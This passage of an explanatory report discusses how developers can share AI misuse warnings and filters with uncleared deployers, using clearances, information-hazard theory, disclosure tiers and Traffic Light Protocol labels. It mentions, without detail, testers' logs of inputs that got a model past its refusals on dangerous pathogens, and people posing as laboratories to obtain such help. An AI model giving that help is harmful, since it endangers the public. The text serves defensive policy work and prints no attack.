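# Sharing AI misuse warnings and safeguards with deployers who hold no security clearance

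## Who needs the warning and why it may not reach them

Companies that train advanced AI models learn from testing how people could use the models to cause harm and what makes that harm less likely. Some governments run their own tests. Most organisations that deploy the models, in hospitals, law firms, schools and laboratories, took no part in the testing and know little about the results, although misuse may well happen inside their products. The problem is how to tell these deployers what they need to know without also telling people who would abuse the information. Governments have long had a system for sharing dangerous knowledge, but it depends on security clearances, and hardly any deployers employ someone who has one. A clearance is a government's formal decision that a person may see classified information up to a stated level.

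The developer is the organisation that trains a model and first makes it available. A host runs someone else's model on its own computers and sells access to it. A deployer builds a model into a product or service, or operates one. "Downstream" means later in this chain than the developer.

### One model, from developer to user

Larkbench, an invented company with twelve employees, sells laboratory assistant software to university groups and small biotechnology firms. The software drafts experimental protocols, keeps track of reagents and answers questions at the bench. Larkbench wrote the software but did not train the model it runs on, which it rents from a cloud company and pays for by the request. Two of the employees are biologists. None of the twelve has a security clearance or has ever had a reason to want one.

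| | What it can see | What it can change |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Its own test results; how it trained the model; use of the model on its own service, and use at a host only as far as their contract allows | The model itself, the filters it supplies, the rules of use |
| Host | Requests and answers on its computers, within the limits of its privacy terms; who pays for each account | Filters around the model, limits on volume, who keeps access |
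| Deployer (Larkbench) | Who its customers are, what they do in the product over months, what they complain about | Its instructions to the model, its product's features, its own filters, who gets an account |
| User | Their own questions and the answers | What they ask |

Real chains are more complicated. Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings AI companies together with civil society and academics, published its *Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment* in 2023 and later added a map of the chain for open models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. The map includes companies that supply data, companies that adapt a model to a special purpose and platforms that distribute the finished applications. One firm can also fill several of these roles at once. If Larkbench had bought access directly from the developer, the developer would also be the host, and a message would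 pass through one fewer company.

No one in the table has all the relevant information. The developer knows what its testers found, but a question about growing a bacterium looks much the same to it whoever asks. Larkbench knows that this question came from a yeast laboratory that has never worked with bacteria and opened its account last Tuesday, but not that the question is cause for concern. Partnership on AI's *Risk Mitigation Strategies for the Open Foundation Model Value Chain*, which grew out of an April 2024 workshop with the software platform GitHub, works through a comparable case, sexual images of real people made without their consent. The measures it describes all depend on someone knowing what to look for: developers can screen the training data, hosts can enforce rules against models tailored to the purpose, and deployers can build in detection and a way for users to report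 abuse.

The workshop's organisers also warned that responsibilities can be missed in such a complex chain, and that thin documentation for downstream companies makes this worse. This is the judgement of practitioners, supported by some studies, and the account includes no count of warnings that failed to arrive. A warning could miss Larkbench, for example, because its contract is with the host. The developer may have no address for Larkbench and may not know that the company exists.

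Closed models, which users can reach only through the developer's or a host's service, ease part of this problem. Partnership on AI points out that they give the developer more direct ways to watch for misuse and intervene, and that a host running a model for its customers can also monitor use. So Larkbench is not alone in watching the model it rents. But it can check more easily than the developer or the host whether the yeast laboratory is what it claims to be.

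### What a clearance is, and who can get one

President Clinton's *Executive Order 12968* (Federal Register, 1995) set the American conditions for access to classified information, meaning information whose disclosure the government restricts by law. Before granting access, an agency must investigate the person's background and reach a favourable decision, and the person must sign a non-disclosure agreement. As a separate condition, the person must have a "need to know".

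The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), which carries out most of the government's background investigations, lists three levels of clearance in its *FAQs* for company security officers: Confidential, Secret and Top Secret. The level only limits how highly classified the information a person sees can be. Someone with a Top Secret clearance has no right to browse classified information, because whoever holds a particular piece of it must first decide that this person needs it, in the order's words, "to perform or assist in a lawful and authorized governmental function".

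That phrase matters for Larkbench because selling laboratory software is not a governmental function on any ordinary reading. One could argue that a company assists a governmental function by keeping its product out of the hands of a would-be poisoner, but the official who holds the information would have to know that Larkbench exists and be persuaded by that argument.

Getting the clearance is harder still. DCSA explains that individuals cannot apply for one; a company with government approval for classified work puts forward an employee whose job requires access. To get that approval, the company needs a government contracting office or an already cleared contractor to sponsor it, under the federal rule in force in July 2026, eCFR's *Entity eligibility determination for access to classified information*. The company must also need the information for a legitimate requirement of the American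 or a foreign government, be organised under American law and be located in the United States. Its senior manager and security officers must qualify for clearances themselves, and foreign owners must not have too much influence over it. Storing classified documents requires a separate approval.

A company like Larkbench would need classified work to get cleared, and it has none because it sells protocol software to yeast laboratories. Hiring someone from the defence industry would not help much, because a contractor employee's clearance generally lasts only as long as the person works for a cleared contractor and can be expected to need it. A biotechnology start-up may also employ several non-citizens, who cannot get a clearance, only a limited authorisation that DCSA reserves for rare circumstances.

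Even so, many people hold clearances. *Personnel Security Clearances* (2025), a report by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, puts the number of people eligible for classified information or a sensitive post at about 5.4 million in October 2022. That figure is best read as approximate, since GAO found that 63 percent of the clearance statistics it checked at seven agencies were inaccurate or incomplete. About 5 million of the 5.4 million worked for the Defense Department or its contractors. People get clearances for government work, which most deployers of AI models don't do.

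People outside government contracts have one route to a clearance. Since 2006 the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) has sponsored clearances for people who protect critical infrastructure, the systems whose failure would badly damage security, the economy or public health. The eCFR lists banks and power plants as examples. DHS's *Privacy Impact Assessment Update for the Private Sector Clearance Program* (2018) describes the process. A federal official nominates the person, normally for a Secret clearance. After an assistant secretary approves the request, the person goes through the usual background investigation.

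This route serves few people. *Revision of a Currently Approved Information Collection* (2022), from the department's cybersecurity agency, CISA, estimates 550 requests a year, down from an earlier estimate of 660. The number of newly cleared people is probably lower still, because the 2018 version of the form was also used for reinvestigations, reinstatements and changes of employer. The statute allows broader use than this. After listing infrastructure owners and industry bodies, it adds "any other person that the Secretary determines appropriate", as quoted in a DHS notice. A federal official could therefore nominate Larkbench's founder, but would first have to think of her.

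A large cloud host is more likely to get a few people cleared this way. But its cleared security chief may read a classified finding and still have no right to repeat it to Larkbench, or to most of her own engineers.

The result is much the same in Britain, where an applicant also needs a sponsor. According to UKSV, the government's vetting service, the clearance belongs to the sponsoring authority, not the individual. Employers carry out a lighter check, the Baseline Personnel Security Standard, on people who will have access to government assets, but the official guidance, *National security vetting*, states that this check is not a formal clearance.

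Uncleared companies do receive information from governments. DHS says the vast majority of what it shares with private companies is unclassified. A clearance is also only one way to establish that a recipient deserves trust. Vetting covers any check of a recipient's identity, purpose or security by a government or company. For example, a host that asks Larkbench for its registration papers and a description of its product has done some vetting.

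### Classified, hazardous or commercially confidential

Suppose Larkbench asks the developer for the biology results from the safety tests, and the developer replies that it cannot share them "for security reasons". That phrase can refer to any of three different situations, and people on both sides of such exchanges confuse them.

The information may be classified. Nuclear weapons design is the standard example, and Clinton's order in the Federal Register requires extra safeguards for the most sensitive part of it. A government laboratory testing whether a model answers questions about weapon design correctly has to compare its answers with the correct ones, so the resulting record stays among cleared people. A member of the developer's staff who passes the record to Larkbench breaks the law, however good the reason. Only the government can clear the recipient or release a version that others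 may read.

The information may instead be hazardous though no government has classified it. For example, a tester at the developer might keep a log of the exact inputs that got the model to drop its refusals on dangerous pathogens. Classification rules would not stop the tester from posting the log online, but the developer holds it back because some readers would use it. This makes the log an information hazard, a risk of harm that arises from spreading true information. Governments also have sensitive unclassified information, which officials keep from general release because it could help an attacker. Its labels can look like classifications, so DCSA has to explain to company security officers that "For Official Use Only" is not one.

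The information may instead be commercially confidential. How the developer trained its misuse filter is a trade secret, and the name of the customer in whose product the abuse was found may be one too. Disclosure would mainly harm a company's revenue or reputation, and the company fears that a competitor would see the information. In its 2022 notice, CISA asks commenters to leave trade secrets and confidential business information out of the public file, and lists two kinds of protected security information separately.

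The distinction matters because each kind of information can be shared under different conditions. Access to classified material requires a clearance and a need to know, but these don't give anyone access to a trade secret. A non-disclosure agreement may be enough for a trade secret, and a legal duty to inform may override the secrecy. The holder of hazardous information has the most discretion, since it can choose the recipients, remove the dangerous detail, or send something else useful instead. If a developer uses "security" to describe all three, its own commercial caution looks like an obligation, and Larkbench cannot tell whether to ask again.

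One document often contains all three. An incident report might name a customer, reproduce the working inputs and cite a classified test that confirmed the danger. Without those details, the report may be only two sentences long, but Larkbench could still act on it.

### A warning and a mitigation

Those two sentences would be a misuse warning, which is a message about a particular way people can use, or are using, a model to cause harm. A mitigation is a measure that makes misuse harder or less harmful, such as a filter, a usage rule, monitoring or a limit on access. In its guidance, the Partnership on AI asks developers for both. It says they should give downstream companies documentation that covers limitations and steps against misuse, and can also provide ready-made tools such as Llama Guard, a model that Meta released openly so that others could filter content in their own applications.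 A deployer can receive only the warning or only the mitigation.

Suppose the developer discovers that people have posed as small research laboratories to get a model's help with dangerous pathogens. It sends Larkbench a new filter without explaining why. Larkbench's programmers install it, and within a week it blocks a customer who studies a harmless plant virus. The customer complains, and a programmer who doesn't know what the filter is for lowers its sensitivity. Nobody checks last month's conversations for misuse because the staff don't know there is anything to find. In the spring, the company adds a feature that can be misused in a way the filter doesn't cover, and nobody at the planning meeting asks about that risk.

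If Larkbench instead gets the warning but no filter, it can immediately reread old conversations, ask new customers for proof of an institution, and tell its support staff whom to call about a strange request. But it will do badly at building technical safeguards. A list of forbidden words written by two biologists who have never worked in biosecurity will block a good part of legitimate microbiology and miss dangerous requests phrased differently. The company cannot retrain a model it rents. It also cannot properly test any safeguard it builds, because realistic test cases are hazardous material that the developer has good reason not to send. It may end up switching off protocol drafting, the feature its customers pay for.

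Without either, Larkbench keeps approving accounts as before and may first learn of the problem when the host notifies it that its access has ended.

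## What makes a safety warning dangerous to share

Larkbench is best off with both the warning and the filter, but whatever the developer writes to Larkbench may reach other people. An employee may forward the message to a friend, a thief may break into the company's mail, or a customer posing as a small laboratory may ask the support desk why it closed his account. Before sending anything, the developer has to work out which sentences would help the people it is warning about.

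### Data, ideas and attention

In *Information Hazards* (2011), the philosopher Nick Bostrom listed about thirty kinds of risk from the spread of true information, three of which matter for misuse warnings.

A data hazard comes from specific data, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen or the blueprint of a thermonuclear weapon. The tester's log poses this kind of hazard because a reader could copy its inputs without understanding why they work.

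An idea hazard can cause harm without such detail. Someone with the right training who hears that a fission reaction could drive a bomb can work out the rest. Bostrom notes that merely demonstrating that something is possible can make others more likely to manage it. Telling a skilled reader that a certain kind of request gets past the model's safeguards would have a similar effect.

A warning can create an attention hazard even when the information is public. There are countless ways to do harm, so an attacker has to search for a good one, and defenders who discuss their worst weakness shorten the search. *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (Lewis, Millett and colleagues, 2018) gives two cases from the history of biological weapons. When Western powers publicly renounced these weapons in the Geneva protocols, Japan concluded that those powers thought the weapons were useful, and developed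 its own. Decades later, American worry about bioterrorism prompted al-Qaeda to start a programme.

The attention hazard is the hardest for a developer to remove. The developer can cut the data from a warning and make the idea vaguer, but it cannot draw Larkbench's attention to pathogens without drawing every other reader's. Silence is also risky, as Bostrom points out, because an adversary who notices someone concealing an idea may infer that it is valuable. Lewis and colleagues add that a public quarrel over whether to release something draws attention to it. A developer that sends a detailed notice to fifty hosts and then asks for it back has probably made things worse.

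### The parts of a warning

The size of this risk depends on what the developer puts in the warning. In 2004 Peter Swire, an American law professor, circulated an article on when disclosure helps security. Byrden (2004) objected in a mailing-list post, *more on A Model for when Disclosure Helps Security*, that the debate wrongly assumed that disclosure meant revealing every detail, which advocates of disclosure do not recommend. A developer can also send only some parts of a misuse warning, which can have up to six.

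| Part | What Larkbench might read | What a defender gets from it | What an attacker gets from it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm feared | People want help with dangerous pathogens | Which customers and conversations to look at first | A hint that the model is useful for this |
| Model affected | Its name and version | Whether the warning concerns its own product | Where to try |
| Weakness | The kind of request that the safeguards miss | Which product features are exposed, and where similar gaps may be | An idea that a skilled person can develop |
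| Method | The exact inputs that worked | A test of whether its own safeguards hold | Something to copy, with little skill needed |
| Signs of an attempt | New accounts from small laboratories asking about work outside their field | A way to search old conversations and watch new ones | A list of things to avoid doing |
| Countermeasure | A new filter; proof of an institution before opening an account | Something to do today, even without the rest | Which routes have closed, and a fix to probe for gaps |

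The method is usually the worst thing to include. Larkbench could do little with it, because the people who build the model's safeguards work for the developer or perhaps the host. A developer may want to include it as proof that the danger is real. *Five Things Not to Do When Discovering a Biosecurity Vulnerability* advises against the equivalent in biology. It addresses people who find gaps in the tools that screen orders for synthetic DNA, and warns that demonstrating a threat in practice can compound the information hazard. It advises them to take as few steps as possible towards an actual biological danger.

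Many harmful projects need several pieces of knowledge. Lewis and colleagues argue that the piece hardest to discover is the most hazardous to share, because it saves the attacker the most work, and that any single piece is less hazardous while many others are still missing. The log of working inputs is therefore more hazardous to share if the model's refusals are the last obstacle than if the attacker would also need years of laboratory practice.

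The danger of sharing the signs of an attempt is harder to judge. Larkbench badly needs to know these signs, because misuse of a model leaves nothing visibly missing. Aitel (2004), of the security company Immunity, made this point against Swire's claim that computer security and physical security do not necessarily differ. People know whether someone stole their chair today, but not whether someone hacked their computer. But an attacker who knows the same signs can use them to avoid detection. In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) use the word "transferability" for how easily defensive knowledge can be turned into a better attack. One of their examples is Grover, a text generator that researchers at the University of Washington built to study fake news. After a detector screened out the articles it recognised, the remaining ones were harder to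 detect unless the researchers trained the detector on many of them.

*What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security* (Swire, 2001), an early draft of Swire's argument, compares a hidden pit with a hidden camera. Once one burglar falls into the pit, the others know to walk round it, but the camera can keep working through many burglaries because the burglars never see it work. Larkbench can likewise keep using the same signs of misuse, provided that its support desk doesn't tell a rejected customer what gave him away.

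The countermeasure is usually the safest part to send, but an attacker with an account can test a filter repeatedly and learn from each refusal. Swire's pits fail under the same conditions. His remedy is to make every attack resemble a first attack, for example by digging new pits between burglaries. Larkbench could partly achieve this by making accounts hard to replace, so that someone it has banned cannot simply open another and continue.

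### The argument for keeping a warning back

The argument for restriction has three premises: attackers do not already know what the warning contains, they would learn it from the release and be able to use it, and they would gain more from the release than defenders would. If all three are true, the developer should withhold the warning.

In his 2004 article, Swire began with two beliefs that cannot both hold everywhere, according to the summary in Cybersecurity Wiki's *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security*. Programmers think there is no security through obscurity, and soldiers think loose lips sink ships. He then asked how much a given disclosure helps attackers and how much it helps defenders, which produces four cases.

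| | Helps defenders little | Helps defenders a lot |
|---|---|---|
| **Helps attackers little** | Public domain | Open source |
| **Helps attackers a lot** | Military | Information sharing |

A detailed misuse warning to deployers mostly falls under what Swire calls information sharing, where disclosure can greatly help both attackers and defenders, so no general rule for or against it settles the question. Swire concluded that disclosure helps defenders more when there are many outside users, no effective way to reach only the friendly ones, and no chain of command to make them adopt a defence. There are many deployers and nobody commands them, which favours disclosure. Whether a developer can reach only the friendly ones depends on how well it can vet them. Military-style clearances and classification are not a promising way to do this, since Swire's 2001 draft concluded that they are generally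 inappropriate for civilian computer security.

A warning is less dangerous if attackers already know what it reveals or could easily find it themselves, which is most likely in software. Shevlane and Dafoe, both then at Oxford, point out that programs contain a constant supply of flaws and that finding one is normally easier than making a scientific discovery, so an attacker may well find it alone. People have made the same argument about AI. In 2019 OpenAI held back the full version of GPT-2, a text generator, for fear of misuse. Two master's students at Brown University then rebuilt and published a version to show that holding it back was futile.

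The students showed that capable people could do it. Shevlane and Dafoe warn against judging by the most capable attackers, because the people who gain most from a release can apply the knowledge but not discover it. Lewis and colleagues conclude that if the likely attackers are few and highly skilled, a developer can share easily discovered information widely, since those attackers probably have it already. But if the likely attackers are many and unskilled, they say, sharing even easily rediscovered information can be risky, because many of them would never have found it themselves.

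The danger of sharing Larkbench's warning depends partly on how the developer learned of the weakness. If its own testers found it, perhaps nobody else knows. If the developer caught people exploiting it, some attackers already know and the deployers don't. Shevlane and Dafoe would exclude the argument that another laboratory will soon publish the finding anyway, because every holder of the finding could make it. They would have each holder ask which decision it would want the whole field to make.

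Some direct evidence supports the idea that attackers learn from public disclosure. *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* compared attacks on software flaws that became public in full with attacks on flaws that went through limited disclosure. After full disclosure, attacks spread faster and reached more of the possible targets, and the risk of a first attack was higher. This is also a reason to think that a limited release, the kind a deployer would receive, does less damage.

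*Is Finding Security Holes a Good Idea*, an older paper on software flaws, describes data on attacks resulting from disclosure as rare. Its main exception is a study in which the total number of exploits grew roughly with the square root of the time since disclosure. On that curve, half of the first year's exploits come in the first three months, which leaves defenders little time to react. Neither paper measured attacks on AI models.

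People may also learn something without being able to use it. Lewis and colleagues note that scientific papers seldom convey the practical know-how of laboratory work, so the same information can be hazardous if a rogue state has it but harmless if a would-be bioterrorist does. They add that this barrier may not last as science becomes more accessible.

**Whether defenders gain less.** Software and biology differ most in how much disclosure helps defenders. Shevlane and Dafoe explain that when someone reports a software flaw, the maker can often write a patch within weeks. The patch removes the flaw completely and often reaches users automatically. Knowing how to make a dangerous virus may give defenders no comparable fix. Some viruses, such as HIV, are very hard to vaccinate against, so people who learn of such a danger may be unable to do much about it. Even a simple mechanical flaw can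 be hard to fix. In 2003 a researcher showed how to work out a building's master key from one ordinary key, and by his own account the only complete remedy was to give up master keys.

Shevlane and Dafoe expected much AI misuse to resemble flaws in locks, which are harder to fix than flaws in software, because it exploits the way people normally deal with each other. Criminals had already faked a chief executive's voice over the telephone, and a software patch can't change people's habit of recognising each other by voice. They tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would make security worse in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than in computer security.

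They were writing in 2020 about research that anyone could read and often models that anyone could copy. A warning about a hosted model is different because the developer or host can change the model or its filter on its own computers, and every deployer gets the change at once. The software comparison works well here, since a website's owner can likewise repair the site for all its visitors. It fails if the weakness is part of how the model fundamentally works, or if people already run copies of the model on their own machines. Also, the harm feared in Larkbench's case is a disease, which may have no equivalent of a patch. The premise that defenders gain less is therefore much stronger before a fix exists than after.

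Even in biology, withholding details for safety can do harm. In 2013 researchers announced a new type of botulinum toxin that existing antitoxins apparently did not neutralise, and they left the genetic sequence out of their published findings as a precaution. According to Lewis and colleagues, this severely restricted the number of groups that could work on a treatment. When other laboratories eventually received strains of the bacterium, they found that an existing antitoxin worked, so withholding the sequence had helped to prolong a false alarm.

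The mousepox case is less clear. In 2001 Australian researchers reported that a modified mousepox virus killed vaccinated mice, and readers feared that someone might do the same with smallpox. Some critics thought the paper should not have been published. Others credited it with prompting work on smallpox drugs, because it showed that a vaccine alone would not be enough. Lewis and colleagues treat the two cases differently because their worst outcomes differ. The toxin would at worst become a new weapon of terror, which may still favour at least limited disclosure, whereas a vaccine-resistant smallpox could threaten civilisation, so disclosure needs stronger reasons.

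### A rule for sharing or withholding

Swire's model only ranks its factors as high or low, which is why Shostack + Friends Blog's *Swire on Disclosure* (2004) calls it semi-mathematical. With numbers, the argument becomes a simple rule:

**Share if G > r × n × H**

G is what defenders gain from the warning. The reach, r, is the chance that the information gets to an attacker, and the novelty, n, is the chance that this attacker did not already know it. H is the harm the attacker would then do. G and H must use the same unit, such as the monetary value of damage prevented and caused.

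Suppose the developer puts the gain from a full warning at 40, the harm at 500 and the novelty at 0.5 (all numbers here are invented). If it can keep the reach down to 0.1, the expected loss is 0.1 × 0.5 × 500 = 25, which is less than the gain, so it should share the warning. If a looser mailing list raises the reach to 0.3, the expected loss is 75 and it should not. The expected loss equals the gain at a reach of 0.16.

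The developer can also change the warning instead of the mailing list. Suppose that leaving out the method lowers the gain only from 40 to 30, because few deployers could have used it, but lowers the harm from 500 to 60, because an attacker would still have to find the working inputs. At a reach of 0.3, the expected loss is then only 9, so the shortened warning can go out even on the looser list.

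The shortened warning is also better for the tighter list, where its net benefit is 27 (30 minus 3), compared with 15 (40 minus 25) for the full warning. The full warning passes the test but is still the wrong one to send, because including the method adds 10 to the gain and 22 to the expected loss. A developer that stops at the first version to pass will tend to send too much. Lewis and colleagues similarly recommend disclosing information in the way that gives good actors the greatest advantage over bad ones. A developer that makes this decision once for whole classes of information and recipients, instead of for each message, has a scheme of disclosure tiers.

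### What the rule leaves out

Nobody knows these numbers. A reach of 0.1 would be very hard to tell from one of 0.2, yet the two give opposite answers in the example. Lewis and colleagues think that uncertainty about a hazard usually calls for caution, because underestimating it does more harm than overestimating it. But if developers applied that advice to every warning, deployers would not learn about the dangers that developers understand least. Lewis and colleagues also say that information that clarifies a hazard is very valuable, and the botulinum case supports this.

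The numbers also change over time. Novelty falls as attackers find the weakness themselves, and the gain may jump when a fix is ready. A developer can delay a warning but cannot take it back once it is sent. The rule doesn't account for this, so a developer following it would send a warning that only just passes, even if waiting a few days for the filter would make it far safer. If people are already misusing the model, though, waiting also allows more harm.

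Another difficulty is that the developer makes the estimates while other people bear most of the consequences. Swire's follow-up article, as summarised in Cybersecurity Wiki's *A Theory of Disclosure for Security and Competitive Reasons*, adds the holder's wish to beat its competitors. That wish can favour secrecy, as with trade secrets, or openness, as when an open standard brings in customers. Swire argues in his 2001 draft that companies with monopoly power are likely to hide more than is good for society, and that government agencies have strong incentives to do the same. Bostrom thinks the best response to an information hazard is in many cases to do nothing about it, but he also quotes the essayist Arthur Kantrowitz on people whose status depends on their access to secrets. A low estimate of what defenders would gain deserves more suspicion when it comes from someone who already prefers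 to keep quiet.

The rule also assumes that one holder decides, but a developer, a host, a government laboratory and an outside tester may all have the same finding, and any of them can release it. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) shows that this leads to too many releases even if every holder cares only about the common good. In the paper's model, each holder estimates the value of releasing the information, with some random error, and releases it if the estimate is positive. The most optimistic estimate therefore determines whether the information gets out. If the true value is −1, so that release would be a mistake, and the errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, a single holder releases wrongly about 16 percent of the time. The chance that at least one holder does so rises to about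 50 percent with four holders and 58 percent with five.

One historical example is the hydrogen bomb. Until the late 1970s, probably only four governments knew how it worked, and each had chosen to keep the secret. Then the staff of *The Progressive*, an American magazine, worked out the mechanism and published it because they believed that secrecy kept the public from scrutinizing nuclear policy.

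One remedy is for each holder to require a higher estimated value before releasing the information. Under one set of assumptions, Bostrom and colleagues calculate that the threshold should be 0.54 with two holders and 1 with four, instead of zero. Holders could also pool their evidence and decide together, but doing so may itself be the disclosure in dispute. *The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013), an earlier version of the paper, suggests deferring to institutions, such as the group of scientific journals that agreed to screen papers for information especially prone to misuse.

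*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* criticizes this advice, noting that the people who proposed the principle admit the historical record does not support it. The model behind the principle assumes that people are as likely to be too optimistic as too pessimistic. If people who hold secrets are generally too fearful, or gain from silence, an occasional disclosure against the others' judgment may correct for this.

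The tester's log is too likely to get out because any one holder can leak it. The same mathematics works in reverse when something requires everyone's cooperation. The two-sentence warning that Larkbench needs, for example, must go from the developer through the host. If passing it on is worth +1 and each of the two companies misjudges it 16 percent of the time, the warning fails to arrive 29 percent of the time, although both companies mean well.

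## Sorting safety information into disclosure tiers

Warnings often get lost because each company judges them from scratch. Fewer would be lost if the developer sorted its information into disclosure tiers in advance, so the host only had to check which tier a message belonged to.

Several groups have proposed tiers for AI safety information, and computer security teams have long used a simpler system of labels. These schemes were meant for researchers, security staff or conference reviewers, so a company like Larkbench has to work out for itself where it fits.

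### Three tiers for biology tests

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose member firms develop the most advanced AI models, published *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI Bio Safety Evaluations* in March 2025. The paper advises testers on what to report after checking a model for dangerous biological knowledge. These checks include benchmarks (fixed sets of questions), red-teaming (trying to draw harmful help out of the model), and uplift studies (measuring how much the model improves people's performance). As a precaution, testers should share something more widely only if they are highly confident that this will not create an information hazard or an attention hazard.

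| Tier | Who receives it | Items that normally stay in the tier | Items that may move, depending on the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public | Anyone | Research question; field of biology; outline of the methods; methods and results of public benchmarks; participants' background; limitations | Models tested; example tasks; method of analysis; main findings |
| Trusted networks | Government agencies, trusted researchers, other developers, key vendors, third-party facilitators | Detailed test methods | Full threat models; detailed analysis of results; ways of enhancing the model for the test |
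| Private | Those responsible for guarding against the risk, such as the developer and, when appropriate, government agencies | Training data; private datasets | Specific vulnerabilities |

Eight of the eighteen items can move between tiers. A public report normally names the models because other researchers need the names to repeat the test. But if one model has a weakness that could significantly increase biological risk, the Forum wants testers to leave out that model's name. The main findings, such as a model's accuracy and its overall risk rating, are normally public too, but testers should not publish findings that point to an exploitable weakness until the developer has fixed it. Sometimes testers can publish an item after removing a detail. For example, a report can print one benchmark question without the name of the virus.

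The Forum's advice on naming models is inconsistent in a way that affects deployers. It tells testers to name a model that is already publicly available, so that outside security experts can help reduce the danger, but another passage favours withholding the name of a model with an exploitable weakness. Both passages would apply to the publicly available model that Larkbench rents if it had such a weakness, and the Forum doesn't say which takes priority. It describes its guidelines as general rather than absolute, which leaves the decision to whoever ran the test.

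The trusted-network tier holds the detail that experts need to criticise or repeat a test. It normally includes the full threat model, a complete account of who could cause the harm and how, but for a threat of very high magnitude that account should stay mostly private. The experts the Forum consulted disagreed about whether testers should publish enhancements, which are techniques for getting the strongest performance out of an AI model, though many wanted them to. Because the experts reached no consensus, the Forum kept the details in the trusted network and suggested that testers might publish general facts, such as how many hours they spent.

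A specific vulnerability, meaning a method of exploiting a particular model, is private, and only those who need the information for a decision should receive it. The holder may share it more widely once a patch has reduced the risk, or after a preset time (the Forum's example is 12 months). The holder may also tell the trusted network that a model can be exploited, without revealing the model or the method.

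The time limit works well if the fix takes less than 12 months. If the weakness has no fix, releasing it on a fixed date helps attackers and does little for defenders, for the reasons that make biology different from software. But without a date, a developer could keep an embarrassing finding private indefinitely. It is safer to use the preset date to reconsider whether to release the finding than to release it automatically. Even a patch doesn't clearly show that release is safe, because a host may still be running the old version after the developer has fixed its own.

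### Where deployers stand in the Forum's scheme

The Forum names deployers among the possible recipients of information about a specific vulnerability, along with developers, evaluators and national security groups. Its list of trusted networks does not name deployers but does include "key vendors", which the Forum does not define. A vendor usually sells to the developer, whereas Larkbench is an indirect customer.

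Read literally, the scheme could let Larkbench receive its most dangerous item but not the threat model that explains why that item matters. The Forum probably did not intend this. Both lists only give examples, so a developer could add deployers to its trusted network without departing from the guidance. The Forum may also have used "deployer" more narrowly, for example to mean the company that puts the model online, which would be the developer or a large host.

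The condition that recipients need the information for a decision helps Larkbench more than either list does. It excludes the working inputs, which Larkbench has no use for, and includes the name of the affected model and the signs of an attempt. But the eighteen items include neither these signs nor countermeasures. The Forum was sorting the contents of a research report, and the parts of a warning that a deployer can act on come mostly from watching customers and running a service. A developer that adopts the scheme has to add the signs and countermeasures itself.

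### Labels that travel with a message

Computer security teams face a similar problem with warnings about hacking, and they have defined the recipients more precisely. The *Traffic Light Protocol (TLP)* is a set of labels that senders use to tell recipients how far they may share a message. It comes from FIRST, an international association of teams that respond to computer security incidents. According to CISA, version 2.0 replaced the white label with CLEAR and added a stricter form of AMBER in August 2022.

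| Label | Who may have the information | Could Larkbench tell its customers? |
|---|---|---|
| TLP:RED | Only the individuals who received it | No, and the person who received it could not tell colleagues either |
| TLP:AMBER+STRICT | People in the recipient's organisation who need to know | No |
| TLP:AMBER | People in the recipient's organisation, and its clients, who need to know | Yes, if they count as clients and need it to protect themselves |
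| TLP:GREEN | The recipient's wider community, but not through public channels | Only those who belong to that community |
| TLP:CLEAR | Anyone | Yes |

If a sender uses GREEN without specifying the community, recipients should assume the cybersecurity community, which would leave out nearly all of Larkbench's biologists. The sender can add further restrictions to any label and has to make sure that recipients understand the labels, which Larkbench's staff have probably never seen. A recipient who wants to share more widely needs the sender's explicit permission. In its *Traffic Light Protocol (TLP) 2.0*, Singapore's Cyber Security Agency likewise tells recipients to ask the agency if they believe that someone outside the limit needs to know.

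For most deployers, the important label is AMBER. FIRST allows recipients to share AMBER messages with their clients so that the clients can protect themselves, but it defines clients as people or organisations that receive cybersecurity services. Renting a language model may not count as receiving such a service. *Traffic Light Protocol (TLP)*, from the Dutch national cybersecurity centre (NCSC), refers instead to the recipient's customers, which would cover Larkbench as a customer of the host. FIRST also leaves it unclear whether Larkbench could then pass the message to its own customers. A developer can settle both points by stating in the message who may forward it to whom.

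A more serious difficulty is that a client who receives a misuse warning may be the attacker, whereas hacking warnings normally go to clients because they are potential victims. Larkbench's customers include whoever is posing as a small laboratory, so a label that lets deployers pass the warning to their customers is usually wrong. The developer could give the host explicit permission to forward a notice to every deployer of the affected model, and mark that notice AMBER+STRICT so that it goes no further.

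The criteria for choosing a label don't quite fit AI misuse warnings. FIRST recommends RED and AMBER when disclosure would threaten the privacy, reputation or operations of the organisations involved. A leaked method for getting an AI model to help with pathogens might do all of that, but the main danger is to people outside those organisations. A developer that applied the criteria literally could give an embarrassing message a stricter label than a dangerous one.

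Traffic Light Protocol (TLP) labels rely mostly on trust for enforcement. FIRST states that TLP is not a formal classification scheme, and CISA considers its lack of legal force a strength because TLP can then work across many kinds of organisation. The White House's *Federal Government Use of the Traffic Light Protocol* (2024) commits American agencies to following the markings unless they conflict with law or policy. The White House's cyber office, ONCD, released this guidance after concluding in *Doubling Down on Trusted Partnerships* (2024) that the government had to be clearer about how it handles information shared on condition of limited redistribution.

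Trust works best among organisations that expect to exchange many warnings, because anyone who leaks one may stop receiving the rest. Larkbench might get only one warning a year, so it would have little to lose. A host could make up for this by adding the labels to its terms of service, so that a deployer who forwarded a restricted notice would be breaking a contract. FS-ISAC, which shares security information among financial firms, has written the labels into its operating rules, as described in its *Traffic Light Protocol (TLP) Designations*.

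FIRST did not intend the labels to affect freedom of information law, so a public university that deploys the model itself might have to release a warning marked AMBER+STRICT if someone requests it. A developer should therefore send public bodies only information that it could accept being made public.

CISA's *AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook* (2025) already applies the labels to AI. It guides AI developers, providers and adopters on voluntarily sharing information about security incidents and weaknesses. It excludes risks to human life and health, so it does not cover Larkbench's warning about pathogens. Its checklist also includes the attacker's input and the model's response. An agency analysing an attack may need these, but a developer should not copy the checklist when writing to deployers.

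### Who checks a decision to withhold

A developer could use the Forum's tiers to sort the contents and TLP to mark each message. But the developer alone would still decide what to withhold, and it has its own reasons to keep quiet. Two proposals from 2026 are meant to open such decisions to challenge. Both concern research papers, but some of their rules would also suit warnings.

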